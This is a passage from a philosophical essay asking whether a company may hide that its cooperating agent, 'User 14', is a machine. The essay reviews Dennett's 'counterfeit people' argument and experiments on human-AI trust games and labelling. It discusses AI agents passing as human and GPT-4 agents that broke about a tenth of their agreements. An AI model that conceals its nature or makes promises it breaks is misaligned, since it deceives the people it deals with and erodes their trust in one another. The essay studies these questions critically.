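The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in The Atlantic in May 2023 that, for the first time in history, anybody can make "counterfeit people" who pass for real in many digital settings. *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the main steps of his argument. Even if we can teach one another to expose these fakes, Dennett writes, "the cost of such deepfakes to human trust will be enormous". He argues that democracy needs the informed consent of the governed, and that counterfeit people can exploit our fears to talk us into policies that leave us open to more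 manipulation. Or we may stop paying attention and become passive. He calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and describes them as weapons that, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce.

Dennett wanted the law to forbid making counterfeit people or passing them along. He proposed a watermark like the EURion Constellation, a pattern on banknotes that photocopiers can recognise. Phones, computers and televisions would detect the watermark and interrupt a fake message with a warning. Anyone who disabled the watermark or passed on technology without it would face "horrific penalties". Companies would be liable for any misuse of their products and of anything those products made.

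The comparison with money helps to explain why a gain for both sides might not excuse the deception. A forged note can pay for ten useful purchases, and if nobody notices, all ten buyers and sellers are satisfied. We forbid forgery anyway, because once enough forged notes circulate, everyone has to check their money, including people who never handled a fake. Dennett saw a similar problem with AI systems that pass as human. According to the journalist Tom Chatfield, quoted in jmason.ie's *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2026), Dennett called their mass release "social vandalism", and the danger is that we lose our shared ability to assess what other people tell us.

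Most of this argument concerns propaganda on a huge scale, which is very different from backup software that saves a tenant some bandwidth. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls the essay alarmist. Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, argues that the need for Dennett's law has grown in the three years since. Only the claim about trust applies to User 14, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the argument.

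Readers of Daily Nous raised an objection from Dennett's own philosophy. He had long held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and aims whenever this helps us predict what it will do. One commenter asked what he could say to somebody who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. Others replied that the danger comes from how useful this is to their builders, and that Dennett never thought everything with beliefs was a person. The second reply seems right. If User 14 were labelled as a machine, Ines could still predict its moves well by treating it as "wanting" to cooperate, but without the label she will also think she has learned something about her neighbours.

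### An experiment with hidden and labelled partners

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested what people learn about each other when some of their partners are hidden machines. They recruited 675 people for a version of the trust game. In each round, an investor with 10 points asked two candidates a question, such as how many points they would return, and read their replies. The investor then kept the 10 points or gave them to one candidate, for whom they tripled to 30. Each candidate decided how many of those 30 points to return if chosen. The investor gained points only if the chosen candidate returned more than 10.

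Each group had five investors and ten candidates. Players were anonymous and pairings changed every round, so nobody could build a personal reputation. In some groups all the candidates were people, and in others five of the ten were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the bots the rules and a made-up personality but no advice on strategy.

In the first study, the researchers didn't tell anyone whether their group contained bots. The bots were much better partners, returning 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the people in the same groups. They also wrote replies more than twice as long. Yet when investors invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. They made the most profitable choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in the all-human groups.

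Investors misjudged how much they would get back, but they had no particular dislike of the bots. Once the researchers accounted for expected returns, whether a candidate was a bot made no difference to investors' choices. Investors thought bots would return 13.7 points, over 5 points less than the bots actually returned. Their estimate for humans was about right in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people who were returning 9.7. They therefore expected a decent profit from investing in people, when on average they lost a little. In the all-human groups, investors' estimates were close to the truth.

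In the second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups they added an icon showing whether each candidate was a human or a bot. Investors who saw the icons favored humans at first, giving them 59% of investments in the first two rounds, but this fell to 42% in the last five. These investors earned an average of 2.7 points less than the most they could have earned, compared with 3.9 points less for investors without icons.

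Even with the icons, investors still expected slightly too little from bots, and the icons did not significantly reduce how much they overrated humans. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the work, adds a third study with 300 more people and 18 rounds instead of 10, in which labels reduced both errors. Investors in that study chose human partners less as the game went on, with or without labels. Those who could see the labels moved to the bots, while those without labels increasingly kept their points instead of investing. The people whose estimates were least accurate withdrew most.

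One result from the first study closely resembles Ines's case. Investors in the groups with hidden bots earned more than those in the all-human groups, but only because they sometimes picked a generous bot by chance. They also had a less accurate picture of other people.

### How a mixed population misleads people

The mechanism is simple averaging. Suppose humans return 11 points and machines 19, and an investor can't tell them apart. If she meets equal numbers of each, the average return is 15, and she will come to expect 15 from everyone. That is 4 too many for humans and 4 too few for machines. If *q* is the share of machines, her estimate is

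11 × (1 − *q*) + 19 × *q* = 11 + 8*q*.

| Share of machines | What she expects from anyone | Error about humans | Error about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 | 0.8 too high | 7.2 too low |
| 50% | 15 | 4 too high | 4 too low |
| 90% | 18.2 | 7.2 too high | 0.8 too low |

She reaches this estimate gradually. In a standard model of learning, people move their expectation part of the way toward each new result. If she expects 12 points, gets 19 from an unlabelled machine and moves a fifth of the way, she will expect 13.4 next time, from humans as well as machines. If the machine were labelled, only her expectation of machines would rise. Jiang and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data and found that investors credited humans with the bots' generosity and blamed bots for the humans' stinginess. The real investors estimated closer to 13 or 14 points than 15, perhaps because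 they started lower and had only about ten rounds to learn.

This kind of error can do harm by making the investor trust humans too much or too little. Suppose the humans become greedier and return only 8 points. The average in an evenly mixed group is still 13.5, so the investor keeps investing and loses 2 points each time she picks a human. Because the machines are generous, she goes on trusting humans who don't deserve it. Suppose instead that the humans still return 11 but the machines return only 3. The average is 7, so she stops investing, and honest people lose her trust because of how the machines behaved.

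Ines could similarly end up judging her neighbours by how a machine, User 14, behaved. After a winter with it, she may conclude that her neighbours reliably return favours, and lend one of them money. If it had cheated her, she might refuse to take in a parcel for Tomas.

These errors occur even if nobody discovers the machine, so a company can't argue that a well-kept secret leaves trust undamaged. But the experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because half the candidates were bots, the bots were unusually generous, and investors could never get to know a particular person. Neighbours have names and reputations, so Ines will learn about Tomas mainly from his own behaviour.

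Jiang and colleagues found no sign of a more hopeful possibility, that people would try to live up to the trust generous machines had won for them. Humans in groups with hidden bots returned no more than those in all-human groups.

### What people carry over to one another

A different fear is that people will trust each other less. Other researchers have looked for this by having people deal with a machine first and then with another person. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two such experiments with 4,171 Americans. Each participant played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner and then ten with a new one, who was almost always another participant. The researchers told some people that the first partner was a bot and others that it was a person. It was always a program, which either always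 cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit for tat.

People who had first played against tit for tat cooperated more with their next partner than people whose first partner had chosen at random, at least for the first few rounds. A first partner who always defected made people less cooperative as the second game went on. These effects were about the same whether people thought the first partner was a bot or a human.

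People who thought they had played a bot were also less cooperative toward the new human partner. Their odds of cooperating were about half those of the other participants in the first experiment and about a quarter lower in the second. In the second experiment, this was partly because people felt less empathy for a partner they knew to be a bot, and that seems to have lingered.

Every first partner was a machine, including those that participants believed were human. The comparison is therefore between labelled and hidden machines, and the labelled ones did more harm to later cooperation between people. This does not support Dennett's view, though the results may at first seem to, because people treated each other worse after dealing with what they knew were machines.

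Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, found much the same in a token-giving game. Two people and two bots formed a ring, and each saw how much the next member had given before deciding how much to give. People who knew about the bots gave about half a token less, out of ten, than people who thought the same bots were human. In a second experiment, which involved no deception, people were also slightly less willing to reward a person for helping a bot (63% did so) than for helping another person (68%). Knowing that a machine is present can therefore make people less willing to reward kindness, even between humans.

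A defender of the trust argument can answer that it concerns what happens once people learn that a friendly stranger was a machine. Harrell and Traeger revealed the deception only after the last round, so participants met their second partner still believing that the first had been human. To test the argument, researchers would have to tell participants the truth between the two games. They would also need a group whose first partner really was human, to find out whether a hidden machine is any worse than a person.

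Some evidence suggests that uncertainty alone does little harm, at least in the short run. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), people played five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. They behaved less cooperatively when they knew that ChatGPT had made the decision, but not when they were unsure, even though they expected others to use it. In the first study by Jiang and colleagues, investors in the all-human groups gave away their points in 93% of rounds. According to the longer version, 55% of the participants in those groups said afterwards that they believed, wrongly, that at least one player was a bot. This suspicion doesn't seem to have stopped the investors from trusting people.

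*A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which a few covert bots that always cooperated raised cooperation among the humans around them, though other experiments found no such effect. The effect of labelling a partner as AI also varies. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed almost as much to a common pot in groups with a partner labelled AI as in groups with one labelled human, and they cooperated at broadly similar rates in a single prisoner's dilemma.

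Dealing with AI can affect how people treat each other in other ways. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed what team members paid attention to and how cohesive the teams were. But this is an effect of AI in general, so labelling the AI might not prevent it. The experiments so far give fairly good evidence that hidden machines can distort what people believe about each other. There is much less evidence that hidden machines make people less willing to cooperate with each other, and no experiment lasted long enough to show a gradual loss of trust across a society.

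### One hidden machine among many

The company could reply that User 14 is one account in one building and nobody could detect its effect on trust between people. Haeg (2017), in *The Ethics of Political Bots*, makes a similar argument about individuals who run human-looking accounts to spread their sincere political opinions. He thinks one person with a few bots has little influence, perhaps less than someone who writes for a newspaper, so any serious problem comes from large numbers of bots.

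But an effect can be too small for any one person to notice and still be large in total. Suppose User 14 brings Ines and the company a combined 4 extra points an evening, but also makes a thousand other people slightly worse at judging strangers, so that each loses a hundredth of a point. None of them will notice, but together they lose 10 points. If each loses only a thousandth of a point, the total loss is 1 point and the arrangement is worthwhile. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The company therefore can't prove its machine harmless on the grounds that no individual feels the harm, nor can its critics show that the harm outweighs the gain.

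If the company may hide a machine because one more makes no difference, so may every other company. This is another social dilemma, because each company does better by hiding its machines, whatever the others do, but all of them may do worse if people stop trusting strangers online. The company would be asking Ines to limit her use of a shared line while it exploited shared trust as much as it could. That is a good reason to judge concealment as a general practice. It is also a good reason for a rule that binds every company, since a company that was alone in labelling its machines would lose cooperation to those that hid theirs.

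Haeg considers what would happen if everyone used political bots. If six million supporters of two candidates ran a hundred bots each, only about one account in a hundred would belong to a real person, and people would start to distrust everyone they met online. He expects this to correct itself, because platforms would limit the number of bots and users would block them as they block spam. However, a limit on bots is already a restriction on the practice, and both remedies work only if someone can spot the bots. Bots that can hold a conversation are much harder to spot than the ones Haeg had in mind in 2017, which posted messages their owners had written beforehand.

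How much hidden machines harm trust may depend on the rule for using them. If everyone hid machines whenever it benefited them, it would probably do a lot of damage. A narrower rule might do very little, for example one that allowed an unlabelled machine only if it treated people about as well as the humans around it did. In the averaging example, people's error about humans depends on the difference between what humans and machines return, so it disappears if both return 11. Under the narrower rule, Ines would learn roughly the right lesson about her neighbours. But the company would have to find out how often tenants let each other down and program User 14 to do so just as often, which would lose some of the cooperation it hid the machine to get.

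## Is cooperating less with machines a prejudice or a reasonable choice?

A company that hides User 14 from Ines may say that she has no good reason to treat a machine worse than a neighbour. Some researchers seem to agree. Talal Rahwan called people's reluctance to cooperate with machines a prejudice in 2019, and he co-wrote *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (2025) with Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues. If this reluctance is a bias, hiding the machine keeps an irrelevant fact out of the decision, like a screen in front of a musician at an audition. But if people have a reason to treat machines differently, hiding the machine stops them from acting on it.

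The answer matters little on Dougherty's account of consent, because even a silly objection to machines can invalidate Ines's consent. It matters more to soft paternalism, which lets the company interfere only if her choice rests on a mistake. Consent in advance is also easier to imagine if the reluctance is a bias, since people may want help overcoming a bias but would rarely want help ignoring their own reasons.

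Cooperating less with machines counts as a bias here if it depends on a false belief, or on something that doesn't affect anything the person cares about.

### Do people expect machines to let them down?

People may cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to act selfishly. If the machines do cooperate, that belief is false, and people would gain by losing it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation against a less flattering one, that people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate.

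Online workers played a game once with either an anonymous human or an AI, and said what they expected their partner to do. The AI chose as people had in the same game, and the researchers truthfully told participants that its developers wanted it to reason like a human. Each point was worth two cents.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Ines's evenings. Chicken is similar, except that mutual defection is the worst result for both players. In the Stag Hunt, defecting guarantees 50 points but mutual cooperation gives each player 100, so nobody gains by defecting on a cooperative partner.

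| Game | Gain from defecting on a cooperative partner | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player** | 30 | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 30 | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Chicken** | 30 | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Trust, first player** | −40 | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
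| **Stag Hunt** | −50 | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

In every game, people expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. They cooperated significantly less with the AI only in games where defecting on a cooperative partner earned them more than cooperating. Mistrust can't explain why the second player in the Trust game was less than half as likely to cooperate with an AI as with a human, because she already knew that her partner had cooperated. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain the results well either. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects on a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than she would have by cooperating, and few people did this.

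This is a problem for the company because, if Ines already expects a machine to hold back, hiding that User 14 is a machine gets her to show consideration she would not have shown a machine, rather than correcting a mistaken fear. Karpus and colleagues ask whether letting AI pass as human could ever be a legitimate nudge, but warn that it might backfire, because people who can't tell whether a partner is human may start to exploit humans too.

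Describing the AI as humanlike may have raised people's expectations. In four further experiments with 636 people, the researchers left out that description. They told half the participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and told the other half nothing about how it reasoned. People still expected the AI to cooperate at least as much as a human, and still exploited it in the Trust game. The results in Chicken were less clear, partly because people cooperated more in general.

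Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, found a similar pattern in a prisoner's dilemma with 402 people. Participants cooperated 52% of the time with partners labelled human and 49% of the time with those labelled bots, which was not a significant difference. But they expected their partner to cooperate in 40.6% of their defections against bots, compared with 29.5% of those against humans. This means they exploited expected cooperation in about 21% of choices with bots and 14% of choices with humans. They defected while expecting their partner to defect too slightly less often with bots (30% of choices) than with humans (34%).

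Other research also suggests that distrust is not the main reason people cooperate less with machines. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well. People were 0.65 standard deviations less helpful and generous to machines, so a typical person dealing with a human was more generous than about 74% of those dealing with a machine. Moral engagement, which includes moral intentions and guilt, was 0.38 standard deviations lower with machines. But people's willingness to rely on a partner when doing so was risky differed by only 0.02 standard deviations, and their strategic choices in economic games by 0.09. Neither difference was significant.

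People seem to rely on machines about as readily as on humans but to do less for them. However, the figure for generosity comes from only nine studies, and the small difference in economic games suggests that the penalty in a case like Ines's may often be smaller than it was in 2019. Zhou and colleagues didn't test what affects the gap in generosity because it varied too little between studies. They found that people liked machines less than humans when the two looked different (by 0.54 standard deviations), but not significantly less when they looked the same. None of the studies used generative AI, so people may respond differently to current systems.

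### Who receives the machine's money?

If people expect machines to cooperate, perhaps they defect because they don't care what a machine earns. In most experiments, they also don't know where its earnings go. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) varied what people knew about this. In the study, 899 people each made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for the chooser. Some had a passive partner, and others chose after their partner had made a move. The table shows how often people shared.

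| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Rate of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | The partner | 29.9% |
| **Machine** | An uninvolved person | 24.3% |
| **Machine** | Its programmer | 23.5% |
| **Machine** | Participants weren't told | 14.5% |
| **Machine** | The machine | 13.4% |
| **Machine** | Nobody | 9.4% |

People shared 16.5 percentage points less with a machine that kept its earnings than with a human, but only 5.6 points less with a machine that earned for an uninvolved person. So about two-thirds of the gap reflects whether a person benefits, which is a reasonable thing to care about.

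Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated *β*, the weight that people give to a partner's payoff when they themselves are ahead. A player in that position values an outcome at

(1 − *β*) × own payoff + *β* × partner's payoff.

*β* was 0.35 with human partners, about 0.25 with machines that earned for a person, and close to 0 with other machines. We can apply these weights to the prisoner's dilemma in the 2021 experiments. Mutual cooperation gives each player 70 points, and a player values it at 70. Defecting on a cooperative partner gives her 100 and the partner nothing, so she values it at 100 × (1 − *β*). That is 65 with a human, about 75 with a machine that earns for a person, and close to 100 with a machine that earns for nobody. A player with these average weights would therefore cooperate with the human and defect on either machine, even if she was certain that all three would cooperate.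 Real people vary a lot, and the weights come from a different experiment, but the example shows that a modest loss of concern can change a decision.

People disliked being behind a machine about as much as being behind a human, but they stopped comparing themselves with a machine when they were ahead. *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) had already described the same asymmetry. Because this indifference to machines appears only when people are winning, it looks rather self-serving.

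### Is it reasonable to feel no guilt?

People's loss of concern for AI partners shows in how guilty they feel. In the last experiment by Karpus and colleagues, a human or AI player could take a safe payoff or, with nothing extra to gain, let a participant decide the outcome. The participant then chose between a dollar each and two dollars for herself. Of the participants given this choice, 43% split the money equally when the other player was human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the other player was an AI. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) reports the same finding.

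People may defect against machines because they feel less guilt, but whether they are right to defect depends on whether guilt would be warranted. If the machine has no welfare, taking its points hurts nobody, and a person who feels no guilt is responding correctly. So, unlike the gender of a musician auditioning behind a screen, the fact that a partner is a machine can determine whether defecting harms anyone.

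Some philosophers would question the assumption that machines can't be harmed. *The exploitation argument against artificial companionship* (2026) argues that exploiting "carebots", machines that befriend people, could wrong the carebots themselves. User 14, which sends backups, is much less likely to be wronged.

People may also think that a machine can't be betrayed. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* reports that participants on a placebo favoured unconditional cooperation more, and tit for tat less, against computers than against humans. The paper suggests that people don't see a computer's defection as a breach of trust because they see no intention behind it. If so, people who exploit machines needn't be hostile to them, and may believe that neither side can betray the other. But the paper also suggests that people may see no point in punishing a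 computer because they think it can't learn. That belief would be false of a program like S++, which responds to what its partner does.

People may also feel less grateful to a machine for cooperating. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people cooperate partly because each side gives up something for the other. A person who could have taken more but didn't has made a sacrifice, whereas people may think a machine is only doing what its designers set it up to do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) likewise describes people who expect a machine to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return.

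The tendency to cooperate less with machines varies by country. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States and Japan play two games. Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but Japanese participants treated both alike. This suggests that exploiting machines isn't inevitable, but it doesn't show which group is right. The Americans may be overlooking a reason to cooperate, or the Japanese participants may be showing consideration for something that can't be harmed.

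### When a person stands behind the machine

Ines can't rely much on the idea that User 14 has no welfare, because the company loses when she grabs the line. The company also makes a sacrifice whenever she holds back, since it settles for 3 points when it could have User 14 take everything and get 5. If she ignores this because she thinks only a machine is affected, she is making a mistake.

Some people do seem to assume, mistakenly, that nobody receives a machine's earnings. When von Schenk and colleagues didn't tell participants where the machine's money went, 41.9% said afterwards that nobody received it. Only 18.2% thought so in a separate group that read the same instructions but had no money at stake. Participants who had kept money for themselves had a motive to believe that nobody else had lost any. This is probably a bias by any definition, and it could affect much of the literature,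 because participants were also told nothing about the machine's earnings in 132 of the 160 earlier experiments the researchers examined.

But the bias is about who gets the money, and the company could correct it by telling Ines whom User 14 works for. If the company instead lets her think User 14 is a neighbour, she is still wrong about who gains and loses.

Correcting the belief might not remove the whole penalty. In a laboratory experiment at Universitat Jaume I in Spain, people who expected cooperation were still more likely to exploit an artificial agent acting on behalf of a human than a human partner (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025, *Exploiting the machine*). This is consistent with the third of the gap that remained when a machine earned for an uninvolved person.

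This remaining gap is the best candidate for a plain prejudice, because a person gets the money in either case. It could still be justified where the partner has done something kind. A person who sends a machine to play for them hasn't personally decided to trust you, so you might owe them less gratitude, although their loss still counts. That justification doesn't apply when the partner is passive, because they have done nothing to be grateful for. It doesn't apply well to Ines either, since the company designed User 14 to cooperate. She might care less about a company's backups than about a neighbour's evening, but that would be a view about companies rather than machines.

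People's responses to a bot's supposed gender are clearer evidence of prejudice. In the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, people cooperated 55.0% of the time with bots labelled female and 40.3% with bots labelled male, a difference about five times the overall difference between bots and humans. People could learn nothing from the label about how a bot would play or whether anyone would benefit, yet they treated the bots differently because of it. Irrelevant information like this ought to be hidden, but a company could do that by not giving the bot a gender, without pretending that it was human.

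### When refusing to cooperate costs money

In a game that people play only once, a player scores more by exploiting a cooperative partner than by cooperating. The people who exploited an AI in 2021 may have been selfish, but they weren't acting against their own interests. Ines's case is different because she plays every evening. Over fifty evenings against tit for tat, she would get 54 points by always taking the whole line and 150 by always cooperating.

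Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that people cooperated with the artificial agent as often as with humans in one-round games, but less in repeated games. This partly conflicts with the 2021 results, which showed a penalty in one-round games. We would also not expect this pattern if people cared only about their own money, because repetition can make cooperation profitable. The pattern supports the view that the penalty is a costly bias, although people who know when a repeated game will end have some reason to defect in the last rounds.

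But people can lose money without being prejudiced. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against robots, in a setting designed to remove both uncertainty about the partner's strategy and concern for the partner. Only 1–2% played exactly as the theory of rational choice predicts. If so few people find the most profitable way to play even under those conditions, some people who defect against a reciprocating machine have probably misjudged the game. People may also calculate more carefully with some machines, however. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that the theoretical threshold for cooperation in endlessly repeated games predicted people's behaviour better when their opponent was a profit-maximising algorithm.

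People's behaviour toward humans can itself be biased, so it isn't a neutral standard for judging how they treat machines. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people worked less well alongside robots than alongside other people, especially when the team shared its pay. They attribute this partly to a lack of altruism toward robots and partly to the absence of social pressure. Some of what people do for one another is therefore a response to pressure rather than a free choice. If Ines holds back mainly because she fears a neighbour's disapproval, she may act closer to her own preferences when she knows that User 14 is a machine.

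Finally, Ines may know how many points she loses by refusing to cooperate and still prefer to refuse. People pay more to shop at a local bookshop or avoid a self-service checkout, and we don't call them biased just because they could have saved money. Suppose Ines values not rearranging her downloads for a machine at *v* points an evening. If both sides take everything, she gets 1 + *v*, so she prefers this to mutual cooperation whenever *v* is greater than 2. An experiment that records only her points will show the same loss of 2 an evening whether she has this preference or has misunderstood the game.

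To tell the difference, someone would have to explain to her the payoffs, how User 14 plays and who benefits from it, and then see what she does. If she began to hold back, her earlier refusal was probably based on a mistake. If she still took the whole line, she might be ungenerous to the company, but the company couldn't say it was hiding what User 14 is to save her from an error.

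## Is concealment needed to win cooperation?

Even if the company is right that Ines has no good reason to treat a machine worse than a neighbour, it still has to explain why it hid from her that User 14 was a machine instead of trying to change her mind. Deception for a good end is hardest to defend when an honest method would have worked as well. Psychologists may deceive participants only when no honest method would work as well, and it seems fair to hold a company to the same standard.

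The benefit of concealment should be measured against a labelled machine that explains how it plays. Suppose 50% of tenants would cooperate by holding back with a labelled machine that sends no messages, 60% with the same machine unlabelled, and 58% with a labelled machine that explains itself. Concealment raises cooperation by ten percentage points over the silent labelled machine, but the company could gain eight of those points honestly. That leaves two points to justify deceiving the whole building, including tenants who would have cooperated anyway.

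Korsgaard would object to the deception even if no honest method worked. Whether one works matters more to people who think a good enough result can justify deceiving someone. If an honest method could win some of the cooperation, only the extra cooperation gained through deception would count in its favour. The 2019 experiment tried only one honest method, a sentence of advice, which failed. Researchers have since tried stronger ones.

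### Letting a labelled machine talk

Crandall and colleagues found in 2018 that simple messages doubled mutual cooperation between people and a machine, but the players didn't know whether they were playing a person or a machine. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested conversation with a partner that people knew was a machine. They recruited 234 people at two British universities and told most of them, truthfully, that their partner was an AI chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

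Each person played seven prisoner's dilemma games, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 points and the cooperator earned none. Some people couldn't chat with the AI, some could chat for three minutes before the first round of each game, and some could chat before every round. A fourth group chatted with another person before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

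| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each game | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| **Human, chat before every round** | 76% | 83% | 80% |

One conversation at the start was enough, and further chat added less than a percentage point. Some arithmetic helps to explain how a few minutes of talk can do so much. Suppose a player thinks her partner will either cooperate until she defects or defect every time. A game lasts five rounds on average. With the cooperative partner, she can expect 150 points from cooperating (30 × 5) and 105 from defecting (37 once, then 17 in four more rounds). With the defector, she can expect 68 if she cooperates once and then defects (nothing, then 17 × 4), and 85 if she always defects. If *q* is the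 probability that her partner is the cooperative kind, cooperating pays when

150*q* + 68(1 − *q*) > 105*q* + 85(1 − *q*),

which means *q* is above about 27%. She needs only modest confidence in her partner, and a partner that proposes cooperation and explains how it will respond to defection can give her that. The calculation is the same for a human and a machine.

The AI also behaved as its messages had led people to expect. It opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more, and when cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in over 80% of cases. It retaliated, so people couldn't exploit it for long. Anwar and Georgalos think further chat added so little because people had few breakdowns with the AI to repair.

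When they could chat, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a human. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance and shrank to 3 points in the last three games, but it makes a large machine penalty unlikely. The researchers didn't test pairs of people without chat, so they can't show that chat removed a penalty. They also ran the two AI groups with chat at Lancaster and the other two groups at Birmingham, using the same software and instructions. The change of university probably doesn't explain a jump of 35 points, but it could partly explain the small gap between human and AI partners.

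The experiment also didn't test an AI posing as human. People who chatted with a human had a partner who defected more often than GPT-5.2 did, so an AI that passed as human might have won more than 76% cooperation. But concealment would have helped only if cooperation had risen above 85%. The first-round figures suggest that the AI label didn't reduce cooperation much, since players made those choices before seeing any moves in that game.

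The company's obvious option is a label and an opening message. In the message, User 14 could say that it runs the company's backups and add the true statement of its strategy from the earlier example. Ines would then know about as much about its plans as she would want to know about a neighbour's.

### When players never meet again

Conversation may work well with Ines because she and User 14 have months of evenings ahead of them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tested conversation between players who would not meet again. In their experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, after each side had sent two messages. The machines ran on GPT-4 and had one of three personalities. "Cooperative" agents cared about both players' payoffs, "selfish" agents cared only about their own,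 and "fair" agents cared about both but put themselves slightly first.

The half of the students who knew whether their partners were humans or machines cooperated 16.9 points less with cooperative agents than with humans, and 26.5 points less with selfish agents. With fair agents the difference was only 3.8 points and not significant, so the researchers conclude that fair agents overcame the machine penalty. That conclusion is probably too confident, because the margin of error runs from 5 points more cooperation with fair agents than with humans to 13 points less, which includes the ten-point penalty of 2019. The two groups were also in different cities, as the students who played fair agents were at a university in Xi'an and those who knowingly played humans were in Kunming.

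Matching human partners wasn't a high standard in this game either. People broke 45% of the cooperation agreements they made with other people and 57% of those they made with fair agents.

The cooperative agents kept every promise, and people took advantage of them. Fair agents broke 9.6% of their agreements. Wang and colleagues suggest that these occasional breaches help, because an agent that sometimes withholds cooperation behaves more like a person who expects something in return. Their evidence is a correlation across three kinds of agent that also differed in other ways, so the breaches may not have caused the extra cooperation. If they are right, though, a company might be tempted to tell Ines that User 14 is a machine but mislead her about whether it will keep its agreements.

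That may not be an improvement. Experts who read the fair agents' reasoning attributed most of the broken agreements to caution or a dislike of unequal results, and few to a plan to exploit anyone. Changing your mind out of caution is less bad than making a promise you never meant to keep. But a company misleads people about how much they can rely on its system if it knows the system breaks one agreement in ten and still lets it promise cooperation without qualification.

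User 14 can avoid this problem because it meets Ines again. It can promise to hold back only as long as she does, so retaliating wouldn't break its promise. An agent that meets each person once has no later round in which to retaliate, so it can protect itself only by defecting immediately. It could honestly say that it usually keeps agreements, but not always. None of these experiments tested whether people would still cooperate with a machine that admitted this.

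### Groups, rewards and punishments

A machine may also be able to win cooperation without talking. Makovi and colleagues tested this with nearly 2,000 people who played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Players divided their tokens between themselves and a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared out equally. A player got back only 0.4 of each token she put in, which made this a social dilemma.

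The researchers told some groups that each player's three partners were machines. All the players were in fact human, so odd behaviour by a real machine couldn't distort the results. The table gives the probable range of the gap in contributions.

| What players could do after each round | Gap between supposed machines and known humans |
|---|---|
| **See only the group's total** | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
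| **See each player's contribution** | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| **Reward one another** | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| **Punish one another** | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| **Reward or punish one another** | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but only the two together removed the gap. The researchers offer an exploratory explanation. When players could only give rewards, those who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three, as if to see whether they could still earn rewards with a smaller contribution. The threat of punishment seems to have stopped this, even though players punished at only 2–4% of opportunities.

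Having both tools instead of one raised contributions by 1.8 tokens among players who thought their partners were machines, but may have lowered them by about 1 token among players who knew their partners were human. The combination therefore closed the gap between how people treated machines and humans, but it did not clearly produce the highest contributions in both groups.

A company could do something similar by giving tenants a small credit for evenings when they hold back and charging them a little for evenings when they take everything. Unlike concealment, this would cost money. But the company is the one that wants its backups to go through, so it seems fairer for the company to pay for them than to deceive Ines.

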